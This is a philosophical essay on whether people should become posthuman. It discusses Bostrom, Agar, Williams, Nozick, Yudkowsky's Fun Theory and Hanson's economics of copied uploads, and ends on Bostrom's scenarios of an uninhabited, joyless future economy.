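Showing that posthumans could have dignity gives nobody a reason to become one. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, which had circulated since 2006, tried to supply the reason. He counted a being as posthuman if just one of three "general central capacities" lay far beyond the present human range:

- healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body
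- cognition, which includes memory, reasoning and attention, but also the ability to appreciate things like music, humour and eroticism
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond with appropriate feeling to events and other people

A mind with immense powers of reasoning and no feelings at all would therefore qualify.

Bostrom argued that some possible posthuman lives would be very good and that, for most people now alive, there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) attacks a stronger claim, that posthumanity will be better than present humanity. Bostrom claimed much less, since he granted that some posthuman lives would be wretched. He also set aside cost, risk and social consequences, so he does not answer Fukuyama or Joy.

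He argued for healthspan and cognition in much the same way. He said that people already want more of each capacity, and that those who have the most of it, who should know best what it is worth, still want more.

Bostrom's best evidence concerns healthspan. In one survey, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But 64 per cent said yes when a later question asked whether living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress. Oddly, more people wanted a long life when it came with restrictions. Bostrom suspected that the first question had prompted people to say what sounded wise, while the second felt more like a real choice. Another study asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 whether they would accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health. About 41 per cent would not give up any time, and another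 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve.

The two studies are good evidence that life is still worth living at 90, but much weaker evidence about life at 900, which nobody in either study had experienced.

The evidence on cognition is thinner, and Bostrom admitted it was anecdotal. It seemed to him that gifted musicians are keener to improve than people with no ear for music. He guessed that this would hold even among prisoners in solitary confinement for life, who had instruments but nobody to impress. Gains in ability don't seem to lose their appeal as ability grows, whereas a hundred dollars means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper. It would be odd, then, if such gains stopped being worth having exactly where the present human range ends. In a footnote he acknowledged that the best musicians may have cared more about music from the start, in which case their enthusiasm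 shows little about the value of being good at it.

Emotional enhancement is harder to judge, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement. Bostrom thought that many kinds of character could be excellent, and that a posthuman character would be much more excellent than any human could achieve unaided. He also thought there might be valuable emotions that our brains cannot produce. We may fail to see their value, as children fail to see why romantic love matters so much to adults.

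A more general argument is that posthumans could live longer, think more thoughts and feel more kinds of feeling than humans can, so a vastly larger range of lives would be open to them. Bostrom asked why anyone should assume that the small part of that range open to humans already contains all the best lives. That is a fair question, but the larger range presumably also contains lives worse than ours, and knowing that it is larger doesn't help us tell which lives are better.

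To make the idea less abstract, he described someone going through the change. At first she is healthier and wittier, understands difficult books better and feels more warmly towards the people she loves. She watches less television and plays the saxophone in a jazz band. By her 170th birthday she has invented new art forms. She plays a game that combines dance, humour and virtual reality, and she is always ready to help people who suffer misfortune.

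Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008) attempts the same thing in literary form. A possible future self writes to a present-day human and urges her to bring it into existence. It asks for three transformations, corresponding to the three capacities: make life secure, increase the power of the mind and raise well-being. The writer repeatedly admits that human words cannot convey its life, and appeals to the reader's memory of her own best moments. This works as an invitation because most people have had moments they wished would last, but it is weak evidence because Bostrom invented the letter's writer.

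Bostrom also replied briefly on effort, limits and giftedness. He wrote that a capacity might be worth more if it took hard work to gain, but could be extremely valuable even if it came easily. Cheating ruins an Olympic medal, but health is worth having however one recovers it. The comparison suits healthspan better than character. Someone who became patient overnight by taking a pill would be just as pleasant to live with, but it is less clear that she would deserve as much admiration as someone who had worked at it for years. Bostrom said that a posthuman could still be vulnerable, dependent and limited. He gave no real answer on giftedness, saying that he was asking whether it would be good to be posthuman, not what the wish to become posthuman reveals about a person.

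### Agar's objection

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepted moderate enhancement, up to about the level of the most gifted humans, but rejected anything far beyond it. In *Humanity's End*, Agar (2010) based this on what he called species-relativism, the view that an experience or way of life that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. On this view, posthumans might have excellent lives by their own standards, and a human could still be worse off for becoming one.

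A blogger who had read the first two chapters filled in the missing steps in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011). With the wording slightly simplified, the result is:

1. Humans should pursue what promotes or honours their values, and avoid what may fail to do so.
2. Experiences and ways of life that members of one species rightly value may lack value for members of another.
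3. Radical enhancement may create beings who do not belong to the human species.
4. So radical enhancement may create beings whose lives lack value for humans.
5. So humans should not pursue it.

The argument depends heavily on the word "may" in its first premise. Agar relied on the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that even a small chance of a very bad outcome can be reason enough not to act. The blogger pointed out that the principle is only a template until someone specifies which harms count, how good the evidence must be and what remedy follows. Without those details, it could just as easily rule out staying human, since that may mean missing something of enormous value.

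Premise 3 is also doubtful. Agar defined a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, and he expected radical enhancement to create reproductive barriers. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubted that these barriers would be any greater than those that now separate people of different cultures or classes. He also thought that Agar's case depended little on the species boundary. A 900-year-old woman who could still have children with an unenhanced man would be human by Agar's test, but she might still have lost interest in everything she once loved. Agar's argument depends on that kind of loss, which can occur whether or not a person has become a member of another species.

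### Does Bostrom have an answer?

Bostrom anticipated a similar objection in the paper he circulated in 2006. The objection is that a clover would gain nothing by turning into a rhododendron, since a thriving clover thrives as much as any other plant, and that the same goes for humans and posthumans. Bostrom replied that a clover has interests only in a metaphorical sense, while a person's interests depend at least partly on what she cares about, or would care about under certain conditions. Many of her reasons also apply only while she has her present nature. For example, she has a reason to sleep because she needs sleep, but this gives her no reason to refuse a change that would remove the need.

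That reply succeeds if Agar meant that our species determines what is good for us. But Agar could take a more moderate position. According to Blackford, he accepted that people want longer lives and greater powers but worried that enhancement might serve some human values at the expense of others.

In Bostrom's own story, for example, as the woman's mind improves, she stops spending her weekends in the pub talking about football with her old friends, and finds new friends with weightier interests. Bostrom says that her life has improved "by any reasonable criteria". Her old friends might disagree, and she might have disagreed too if asked beforehand.

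Agar and Bostrom had already argued about whose opinion should count, in letters that the *Hastings Center Report* printed as *Human vs. Posthuman* (Hughes, Bostrom and Moreno, 2007). Bostrom used the philosopher David Lewis's theory that, roughly, something is a value for you if you would want to desire it once you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking clearly. On this theory, some of our values could be things that only a posthuman could fully experience. Agar answered that Lewis was describing the values we have now, not those we might acquire through a lobotomy, decades of heroin addiction or radical enhancement.

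Agar's argument is stronger on this point. A heroin addict knows from experience what the drug is like, but her approval of it does not show that taking it is good for her. If a change alters the person who judges it, her later satisfaction cannot show that the change was good. The same problem affects Bostrom's favourite comparison, with a child who grows up. Nearly everyone thinks that growing up is good for a child, but the people who say so are adults, whom growing up has already changed.

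Bostrom's argument was stronger when he appealed to values that people already hold. Agar had named the elimination of horrible diseases as a universal value, and Bostrom remarked that avoiding cancer is still desirable at seventy. He estimated that ridding the world of lethal diseases would raise life expectancy to around a thousand years if other causes of death stayed the same. People can therefore want a posthuman lifespan for human reasons. Agar objected that if nobody died of old age, people might have to choose between long life and having children, and he did not think it irrational to prefer children. On intellect, he compared Bostrom to a buyer who gives up a good house for one he has never seen.

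Bostrom answered the general claim that a human cannot benefit, by human standards, from becoming posthuman. His case is convincing for health but much less so for a radically different intellect or set of emotions. He listed conditions that would make a change most likely to preserve the person: she keeps and goes on using her old capacities, retains many of her desires and relationships, and freely chooses each step. He meant these conditions to protect her identity, but they would also protect much of what Agar thought she would lose. However, he did not show that real enhancements would meet them, and some good path could exist even if, as Agar feared, most are bad.

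People often make choices that will alter their values, such as becoming parents or joining the army, and most of us are open to some change of that kind. But someone who wants to be a doctor can talk to doctors, whereas nobody has yet met a radically enhanced person. Blackford therefore recommended approaching radical enhancement through moderate ones, with pauses to assess the results. Later users could then consult earlier ones. The drawback of gradual change is that people's standards might shift a little at every pause.

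### What both sides want to keep

Much of the disagreement is about means, because Kass and Bostrom both valued the capacities for affection and worthwhile activity. Kass dreaded a future of souls without loves and longings. Bostrom would have dreaded it too, so he made the 170-year-old he imagined warm-hearted. Neither believed that intelligence would guarantee these capacities. In the 2007 letters, Bostrom conceded that a posthuman with a superior mind and keen senses might be morally corrupt or blind to some kinds of value. Agar warned that posthumans might mistreat the less powerful, as people always have.

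James Hughes, a transhumanist who wrote in the same exchange, asked whether it would be acceptable for some posthumans to remove all their fellow-feeling for mere humans. His conclusion, which Fukuyama could have accepted, was that our descendants must keep the capacity for solidarity, even if this limits what people may do to their own minds.

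## Would there be anything left worth doing?

Hughes wanted our descendants to keep their capacity for solidarity, and the posthuman in Bostrom's story was always ready to help people in trouble. If the future went as well as these writers hoped, she might not find anyone to help, because nobody would be ill or poor and machines would do any remaining work better than she could. She would also have thousands of years to fill, a problem that worried philosophers well before machines did.

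### Three hundred years of being forty-two

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that endless life would be intolerably dull. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which a sixteenth-century court physician tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. One dose lasts three hundred years. When the play opens, she is more than 330 years old and has become cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses a second dose and dies. Williams thought everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her.

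Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, explain that his argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A conditional desire assumes that one will go on living. A patient who wants to die can still want pain relief for as long as she is alive. A categorical desire, such as the wish to finish a book, gives her a reason to go on living. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

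1. A person has a reason to go on living only while she has categorical desires.
2. To remain the same person, she must keep much the same character, and so much the same categorical desires.
3. Given enough time, she will satisfy those desires or lose interest in them.
4. So in the end she has no reason to go on, or else someone with different desires has taken her place.

This is close to Vinge's choice between a tape loop and a stranger. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin doubt the second premise, and so should anyone who accepts Parfit's view that survival comes in degrees. But they mostly criticize the third. They think three hundred years is far too short to lose every interest. They also quote the philosopher Connie Rosati, who points out that some people find nearly everything interesting and others are content with very little. If she is right, boredom depends on the person, and Williams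 cannot show that it must come to everyone.

The philosopher A. G. Gorman therefore defends the weaker claim that some people with special psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That is a sensible warning against any immortality that people could not end. Makropulos ended hers by refusing to take the elixir again, and anyone with the same option would risk much less by trying a few centuries.

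### Pleasures that come back

John Martin Fischer had first replied to Williams in 1994. He agreed that some pleasures exhaust themselves. A man who climbs a mountain to prove he can may never want to climb it again. But other pleasures, such as good food, music, sex and prayer, are repeatable. The blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020) stresses in its summary of the paper that such pleasures need suitable spacing. Given that spacing, Fischer saw no reason why they should ever run out. The philosopher Corliss Lamont made the same point about cool water, which he had been drinking for sixty-two years and still loved.

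Fischer imagined someone who has good meals and beautiful music every week, and great sex once a month, for ever. He thought she would have some reason to prefer this life to death, even though it lacks much of what people care about.

Lamont's example of enjoying water is less helpful for posthumans than for people, because he enjoyed it only as long as he kept getting thirsty. Many other repeatable pleasures also depend on a recurring bodily need. Moravec expected uploads to drop their simulated bodies to save computing time, and an upload that did so would have to keep something like thirst on purpose to go on enjoying these pleasures.

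Other replies to Williams appeal to projects. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) lists the pursuit of knowledge, love and friendship, and self-improvement as desires that people might never exhaust. The supply of these things grows, but Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that pessimists picture it as a library with a large but finite stock of books. A reader who sets out to read every interesting novel will find, when she finishes her list, that other people have written more.

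The philosopher Shelly Kagan wrote that there would always be another unsolved mathematical problem, but that after a million years you would no longer care. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that the value of an experience is more than the information you take away from it. It would be bizarre, they argue, to say that you had had many friends and had now got all there was to get out of them. Their answer is convincing for friendship but less so for mathematics, where much of the pleasure lies in finding things out.

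A different kind of boredom might come from having no deadlines. The philosopher Todd May suggested that if there were always time to try something later, less would be at stake in anything people did. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that this applies only to someone who cannot die at all. A person who is immune to ageing and disease can still die in an accident. The researcher Steven Austad calculated that such people would live for 5,775 years on average, so they would still have reasons not to put things off. But an upload with backup copies in several places could expect to last much longer, so May's worry may still apply to uploads.

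Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin begin their list of projects that might never end with curing diseases. They argue that new diseases keep appearing, so there will always be more to do. That may be true, but after the Singularity machines might cure each new disease within a day, so the problems could be endless without any of them needing a human being.

### What people want besides pleasure

Machines of that kind could presumably supply pleasure as well. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked whether anyone should accept pleasure supplied this way. In his thought experiment, you float in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose your experiences two years at a time, and while you are in the tank you do not know that none of it is happening. Nozick thought most of us would refuse because we want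 to do certain things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make up.

He then imagined two more machines to supply what the first one lacked. A "transformation machine" would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and a "result machine" would produce in the world any result that you would have produced. He still found something missing, and was disturbed most by the idea that the machines would live our lives for us. Of the three, the result machine is the closest to a helpful superintelligence. Its owner would get all the results she was working toward, but she would not have brought them about herself.

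Much of the objection to the tank does not apply to a virtual world in which uploads live together. They would know where they were, their friends would be real, and what they did to one another would have consequences. Nozick wrote in 1989 that a shared illusion would be less objectionable than a private one, though he still objected to it.

His argument also relies on readers refusing to plug in, and not all do. In the comments on *Local Ordinances of Fun* (Alicorn, 2012), a LessWrong post, one reader wrote that he would sign up without much hesitation if the machine worked as advertised. Another asked him to imagine being Abraham Lincoln. Inside the machine, Lincoln could free the slaves at once and without a war, but they would be virtual slaves. This is a better example than Nozick's great novel because Lincoln clearly would not have got what he wanted. But it works only because there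 were real slaves to free. In a world without serious wrongs to put right, Lincoln would lose less by entering the machine.

In a 1943 essay for the weekly *Tribune*, signed as John Freeman, George Orwell asked why nobody wants to live in the utopias that writers describe. H. G. Wells imagined worlds without war, disease and poverty, which everyone would like to abolish, but readers didn't want to live in them. Orwell thought Jonathan Swift wrote brilliantly about human vice but made his ideal beings, a race of reasonable horses, dreary. He found the Cratchits' Christmas in Charles Dickens convincing because for once the family has enough to eat. Orwell compared most inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. He concluded that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot imagine it, except by contrast with something worse.

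Orwell's evidence shows more about books than about lives. People want contented marriages even though these make dull novels. He may well be right that pleasure needs contrast, but an appetite before dinner provides enough, and Dickens's Cratchits would have enjoyed their goose without the threat of going hungry. Orwell himself suggested that socialists should aim at human brotherhood and let happiness come as a by-product.

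### The man who carved table legs

In Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, an upload called Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and looks forward to reaching 200,000. Before that, he learned all the higher mathematics in the library and proved new results in group theory. He has written over three hundred comic operas and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain. A program he calls his exoself gives him a new vocation at random intervals and adjusts his mind so that it enthralls him.

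Peer has solved Williams's problem, since he will never lack a categorical desire. Yudkowsky nevertheless called the passage "utterly horrifying" in *Complex Novelty* (2008). He objected that Peer learns nothing from the latest table leg that he had not already learned from the others, and that a mind that changes so little "is scarcely experiencing time". His objection applies equally to a mind that makes room by forgetting and then repeats an old discovery with delight every thousand years. Most of that life is wasted by Yudkowsky's standard, but it could be a good one by Fischer's, provided the delight is real.

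Some of Yudkowsky's readers defended Peer. One pointed out that Peer's exoself chooses his tasks at random, so he may not have run out of harder ones, and the passage does not show that anybody would. Another asked whether Yudkowsky would refuse to carve even four legs to make a table, and wanted more respect for the simple pleasure of doing things.

The transhumanist David Pearce has predicted that technology will make boredom "neurochemically impossible". Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) remark in *Artificial Fun* that a mind altered this way would have fun washing dishes nonstop. A posthuman may therefore be able to abolish the feeling of boredom fairly easily. It is harder to show that a mind without such alterations could live for a million years and still find new things that deserved its interest.

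### Singularity Fun Theory

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Singularity Fun Theory*, had already tried to show this. He ruled out two easy answers, stimulating the pleasure centre directly and switching off the sense that one is repeating oneself. He wanted to describe a single inexhaustible kind of fun that relied on neither. He allowed at the start that there might be other kinds, but later called his conditions necessary as well as sufficient. Fischer's repeatable pleasures are a good reason to reject the claim that they are necessary.

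Yudkowsky's candidate for something worth doing was solving complex, novel problems that contain smaller problems, which contain still smaller ones. His main example was the Rubik's Cube, and he returned to it in 2008. Someone who has never seen anything like a Cube has a great deal to learn from it. She discovers that a fixed sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that no sequence of moves will reach certain arrangements. (As a child, Yudkowsky spent months on a Cube before he found that somebody had taken it apart and put it back together in one of those arrangements.) She may still enjoy a second scrambled Cube, but it won't give her the same shock of discovery.

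A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions. Many of them look like separate puzzles to a player until she has a method, which makes them all the same puzzle. She then has to invent a new game to get more real fun out of the Cube. For example, a friend could make just a few moves, and she could try to work out what they were and reverse exactly those.

A human might see a four-dimensional Rubik's Cube as a new problem, while a posthuman would recognise it as one it had already solved. Whether a problem is novel therefore depends on how well a particular mind generalises. Yudkowsky inferred that posthumans would quickly tire of human challenges but would not be easily bored in general. Humans, by comparison, tire of things that could keep an ape busy for years, but they have more interesting things to do.

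He doubted that abstract problems alone would keep anyone going for a million years, so he added emotional involvement. He modeled it on hunger, since people enjoy the smell, taste and chewing throughout a meal rather than getting a single burst of pleasure in proportion to its calories. Engineers could connect similar drives to problem-solving, with rewards for smaller steps and tension that rises as a goal gets near. The range of rewarded steps would have to be so large that they were nearly always new. Social drives could be attached to increasingly complicated games with many players.

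Another worry was that a mind able to inspect all its own workings would see only mechanical steps. Yudkowsky imagined a woman, Carol, who carries out by hand the computations of a superintelligence that is having fun. Carol would soon be very bored. He proposed that the mind's sense of repetition should ignore this lowest level, just as people don't get bored because their visual cortex keeps processing images. This breaks his own rule slightly, but it seems harmless, since the mind would still notice when it repeated itself in anything it cared about.

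He also admitted that a passion for the Cube is arbitrary, but he replied that the human passion for fat is arbitrary too, and that eating fat is repetitive as well.

### How fast would the supply grow?

The theory works only if new problems appear at least as fast as minds use them up. Yudkowsky noted that the number of possible problems grows exponentially with the length of their descriptions. N bits can encode 2ᴺ different descriptions, so adding ten bits multiplies the number by 1,024. He thought the amount of fun probably also grows exponentially with intelligence, but conceded that he could not show this mathematically.

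However, different descriptions may amount to the same problem. It takes 66 bits to specify one position of a Rubik's Cube, but all 43 quintillion positions are one problem to someone who has a method for solving the cube. The number of distinct problems for a mind is therefore about 2ᴺ/g, where N is the length in bits of the descriptions it can handle and g is the average number of descriptions it treats as the same. An enhancement that lets the mind handle descriptions ten bits longer multiplies 2ᴺ by 1,024. If it also multiplies g by 1,024, the mind has no more distinct problems to work on than before, and if it multiplies g by more than that, the mind has fewer.

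Yudkowsky cited the step from ape to human as evidence that this won't happen. Humans generalise better than apes and have more kinds of fun, so the supply of fun seems to have grown faster then than the ability to generalise. But this is only one case, and nobody has measured either quantity.

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that the exact rate at which the supply of problems grows with the size of a mind hardly matters. Some problems become too easy as a mind learns, but others that were impossible come within reach. For example, it is easier to invent group theory after solving Rubik's Cube. Even if the supply grew only as N², he wrote, there would be more fun than anyone could handle. If N is the size of a mind, Moravec's figure of 10¹⁵ bits gives 10³⁰ problems, which would last about 3 × 10²² years at one a second. But Yudkowsky gave no reason to expect N² rather than far slower growth. If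 the supply grew only as the base-2 logarithm of N, the same mind would have about fifty problems.

Yudkowsky also looked for support in the theory of computation. The Busy Beaver number for N is the largest number of steps that a simple idealised computer with N internal states can take if it eventually stops. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth is 47,176,870, which an online collaboration proved in 2024, decades after researchers had found the machine that reaches it. No single program can compute the whole series, and this suggested to him that there is no end to deep insights that earlier ones do not cover. He called the argument inconclusive, and he expected readers to object that they did not want to study the odd behaviour of slightly larger machines until the end of time.

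Ziesche and Yampolskiy tried to make the question precise by representing a mind x and a piece of information y as strings. They counted y as fun for x if x can turn y into knowledge and either has never done this with y before ("novelty fun") or enjoys the process, whether or not y is new ("process fun"). Fischer's repeatable pleasures count as process fun, since a person can enjoy the same painting many times in different moods. The novelty condition is too generous, because it counts every unread page of a telephone directory as fun, although they acknowledge that plenty of new things are boring. Even with this definition, they could not prove that the supply of fun is infinite, either for minds in general or for human minds.

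### Challenge, gods and other people

Yudkowsky replaced his 2002 essay with the Fun Theory Sequence, a series of posts that includes *Complex Novelty*. He condensed its advice in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009). Novelty was now only one requirement among many, and most of the others concerned a person's place among other minds.

He wanted utopia to remove drudgery but keep challenge, since making a video game easier does not always improve it. He wanted people to do interesting things with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understand how to build, as hunter-gatherers did when they strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes. He also wanted their choices to have lasting consequences, because even a long series of excellent games does not make a life story.

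The Sequence also dealt with powerful machines, which the 2002 essay had mostly left out. Yudkowsky thought that people should not have to compete on equal terms with vastly superior minds, because most people dislike being overshadowed. He suggested keeping such minds well away from human activities, or changing people so that they do not mind being unnecessary. He saw a milder version of the problem in modern life. Many of our ancestors could be the best at something in their bands of about fifty, but few people can be the best at anything among six billion.

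Yudkowsky considered other people the best remaining source of complexity. Human minds are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and sympathy makes dealing with them unlike operating a machine. He therefore warned against offering people artificially perfect lovers, who would make life easier but also reduce people's need for one another.

In 2002 he proposed connecting the pleasures of food or sex to new kinds of problem. By 2009 he was more cautious about editing minds, and advised changing the environment first and preferring small changes to large ones. This was wise, but if engineers should not simply make people care about ever harder problems, the theory needs another source for that caring. The Sequence mostly suggests relationships and shared projects.

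### Helping people who need no help

In 2002, Yudkowsky had found relationships a difficult case, because people often show love and kindness by helping each other. He reasoned that to help a loved one, you have to give her something she badly wants and could not get alone. In a safe world, her life may never be in danger. She might still want to conquer a kingdom in the online game *EverQuest* and need an ally, but the help would matter only if failure made her unhappy.

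He considered letting people keep a limited amount of unhappiness, or adjusting their emotions so that giving someone a great benefit felt as satisfying as preventing a disaster. In a more elaborate idea, a person would feel unhappy about lacking a kingdom only if her exoself predicted that she would get it one day. He also imagined acting out an episode of *The X-Files* and rescuing a partner who was really a puppet run by an AI. Caring desperately about a puppet seemed to him close to self-delusion, and he preferred games with real people. He wrote that he would not be disturbed if altruism became rare, as long as everyone got at least one chance at it.

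The later Sequence accepts that a good world will "run low on victims to be rescued". That seems right, since it would be perverse to keep some people in danger for the moral benefit of others. People in such a world could still care about friends, truth and common projects. A lifeboat crew does not become less brave in a year without storms, but posthumans might go ten thousand years without needing to rescue anyone, and people who can edit their minds may see little reason to keep a disposition they never use.

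### Whose idea of fun?

In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, a reply to the 31 laws, Alicorn thought that several of them described Yudkowsky's own tastes. She liked to know in advance what was coming, and his rule that the future should hold surprises made her want to scream. She also did not want to make everything herself. If she had to live by her own strength, she wrote, she would have to be extraordinarily bored before she ever picked up a flute, because whittling did not interest her. Other people could make flutes, and she could do something for them in return.

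Her more general objection was that any restriction in such a world would be somebody's fault. In ordinary life, nobody is to blame when a person has no flute. But if a powerful AI could supply one and refuses because a designer believed in self-reliance, that person has a grievance. She compared such restrictions to busywork at school.

Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the laws were meant to train readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias, not to be enforced by an AI. One intended lesson was that nobody should try to write such rules by hand. This answers the charge of coercion but doesn't show that the laws describe most people. One reader remarked that nobody in literary utopias watches videos of kittens, although, judging by the internet, people would want hundreds of hours of them.

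The same doubt applies to Yudkowsky's emphasis on insight. A reader of *Complex Novelty* pointed out that becoming a world champion in athletics involves relatively little insight, yet people pursue it. Yudkowsky's theory may describe very well what would keep a curious programmer happy for a million years, but it needs additions for people who would rather run, garden or look after babies.

### Deep redundancy

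Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumed that people survive, share their wealth sensibly and develop every physically possible technology, including the means to control their own minds completely. He called the result a solved world, and asked what people would do in it.

In what he called shallow redundancy, machines do all the work that people now do for pay. That might not be so bad, since many people have led good lives without jobs, playing sports, studying and bringing up their children. Deep redundancy extends to these activities too. People exercise partly to stay healthy, and in a solved world a drug or a medical device would keep them just as fit. They study to know things, and a machine could put the knowledge directly into their brains. Even shopping would lose its point once a program could predict what a customer would like more accurately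 than she could.

In 2008, a reader of *Complex Novelty* saw a problem with learning once people can copy insights from one brain to another. Copying would take no effort, he wrote, and learning the old way would be no true victory because it would mean pretending that copying did not exist.

Bostrom answered that five kinds of value could survive. The first is pleasure, which would be abundant. The second is the texture of experience, since posthumans could be absorbed in beautiful or profound things as well as feel pleasure. The third is activity for its own sake. The fourth is artificial purpose, as when game players adopt a goal so that they can enjoy pursuing it. The fifth, which he called sociocultural entanglement, covers purposes that come from a person's ties to other people, traditions and her own past commitments.

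Artificial purpose answers the reader's complaint better than it may seem to. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that dropped it in for her would not do what she wanted. Chess players know that computers play better, and they keep playing. But games are usually only part of a person's life. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people in utopia would have nothing to do except play games. He ended the book by imagining that they could not bear this and began to persuade themselves that their games were necessary work.

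Peer is a useful test of Bostrom's list. He has pleasure, and his work absorbs him completely. He carves for the sake of carving and has set himself a target of 200,000 table legs. That gives him at least three of the five values, and perhaps a fourth if carving table legs can be a profound experience. Egan gives him a companion, Kate, but Peer works only for himself. No other mathematician will ever see his theorems, the audience at his operas was made up of puppets, and he has lost interest in his neighbours. A man who carved table legs for his friends' tables would be much less disturbing. If Peer's life seems horrifying even though he enjoys it, the reason may be less that his work is repetitive than that it is for nobody else.

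The fifth value therefore matters most to whether people would still have anything to do. A girl who wants her father to be the one who teaches her to swim gives him a task that no machine can take over, even one that could teach her faster. But he would lose that task if she stopped wanting him to do it, for example because she liked a machine companion better or had edited her wishes so that any good teacher would do.

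## Would competition remove consciousness, love and play?

A father can teach his daughter to swim only if he can afford to take the afternoon off. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom took this for granted because he assumed that people would share their wealth sensibly. Twenty years earlier, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) did not make that assumption, and asked what would happen to people who love and play if they had to compete for resources with minds that did neither. For the economics, Bostrom referred readers to Robin Hanson, who had already worked out what happens to wages once employers can copy workers.

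### Why copying brings wages down

In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) supposed that designing an intelligent machine from scratch is extremely hard. Computers might then match the power of a brain well before anyone knew how to program them to think, and meanwhile neuroscientists might learn to upload a brain without knowing how it works as a whole. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as she knows the language it is written in.

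His example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She has no strong feelings about having a double, and she would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy would start from nothing. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy could even borrow the money for its own brain and body, if it could earn enough to repay the loan.

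In symbols, let w be the yearly wage for her kind of work, s the cost of running one copy, d the yearly repayment on its loan, and x whatever the copy needs on top to be glad it exists. She goes on agreeing to copies as long as

w > s + d + x.

Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and so lowers the wage. Suppose running a copy costs $1,000 a year, repayments are $200, and the lawyer wants another $800. She will stop copying herself when the wage falls to $2,000. But a colleague who wants only $50 will continue until it falls to $1,250, and lawyers who want more will lose their work to her copies. There would then be more contract lawyers than ever, and a large share of them would be copies of her. Hanson concluded that wages would fall to the lowest level that any such lawyer would accept. Only a few people like her would be needed, provided there were still too many of them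 to agree to keep wages up.

Hanson described two limits at which wages could stop falling. They would stop at a "values limit" if no capable person thought another copy worth making at the going wage. Otherwise they would fall to a "subsistence limit", where a poorer copy could not work well enough to pay for itself. Few productive people today would accept subsistence wages, so wages would reach the values limit first if values stayed the same.

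Hanson expected competition to change what uploads valued. The uploads who made the most copies would be those who valued life even when it was hard, and their copies would inherit that attitude exactly. Investors would speed up this change by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay them. Successful uploads would regard ending a copy that had run out of money as little worse than drinking too much at a party and forgetting it. They would rarely want children, who would cost far more than another copy of a trained adult.

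This process would favour lineages with the best long-term return on investment, including investment in leisure, so it would not make uploads as poor as possible. A lineage that copied itself wildly would go broke. Selection would remove "frills", meaning consumption that does not pay for itself in later output. The lawyer would still take holidays that made her better at her job, but not ones she merely enjoyed. Moravec had expected much the same of immortals, in a passage that Hanson especially liked and sent to the Extropians list in May 2000.

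Hanson was nonetheless cheerful about the result. Total wealth would rise, and ordinary people who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. The uploads would have chosen many poor copies over one rich one, much as parents give up money and leisure to have children. This argument is good for the first lawyer but weaker for her successors many rounds later, because by then market competition will have selected for minds that approve of these conditions. Agar's objection to Bostrom, that a change can alter the person judging it, also applies here.

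### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

Bostrom wanted to undermine what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution has led to better and better things and will probably continue to do so. Past progress is poor evidence that progress will continue. Even if life had died out early on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it arose, any observers would be on the remaining planet, looking back on unbroken success. He then described two futures in which minds keep becoming more complex and everything we value disappears. He wrote that the paper "will not claim that this is what will happen", and said we have no strong reason for or against thinking that evolution leads there by default.

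In the first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, neuroscientists learn to separate an upload's mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Instead of doing its own accounts, an upload buys time on a module from Arithmetic-Modules Inc. It hires a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it hands its personal decisions to an executive module that scans its goals and manages its assets. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out.

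The resulting economy might contain structures far cleverer than any human but no conscious beings. Bostrom called this an uninhabited society. Corporations already show how this could work, since they are complex and capable, but most people think they matter only because of the humans inside them. Bostrom feared that the future would lack "the right kind of machines", the ones whose welfare matters, though he did not object to replacing neurons with silicon.

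Bostrom also gave a reason why this might not happen. Perhaps a mathematics module works well only with a language module tailored to it, and both must fit the executive module. The most efficient bundle might then be about the size of a human mind. Economists have asked a similar question about firms, which do much of their work in-house because contracting out every task would cost too much. Bostrom cited that literature but saw no compelling reason to be confident that human-sized minds would be the most competitive.

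In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious, but humour, love, games and the other activities Bostrom lists as worthwhile become rare or vanish. This happens because the fittest workers do nothing but repetitive labour aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

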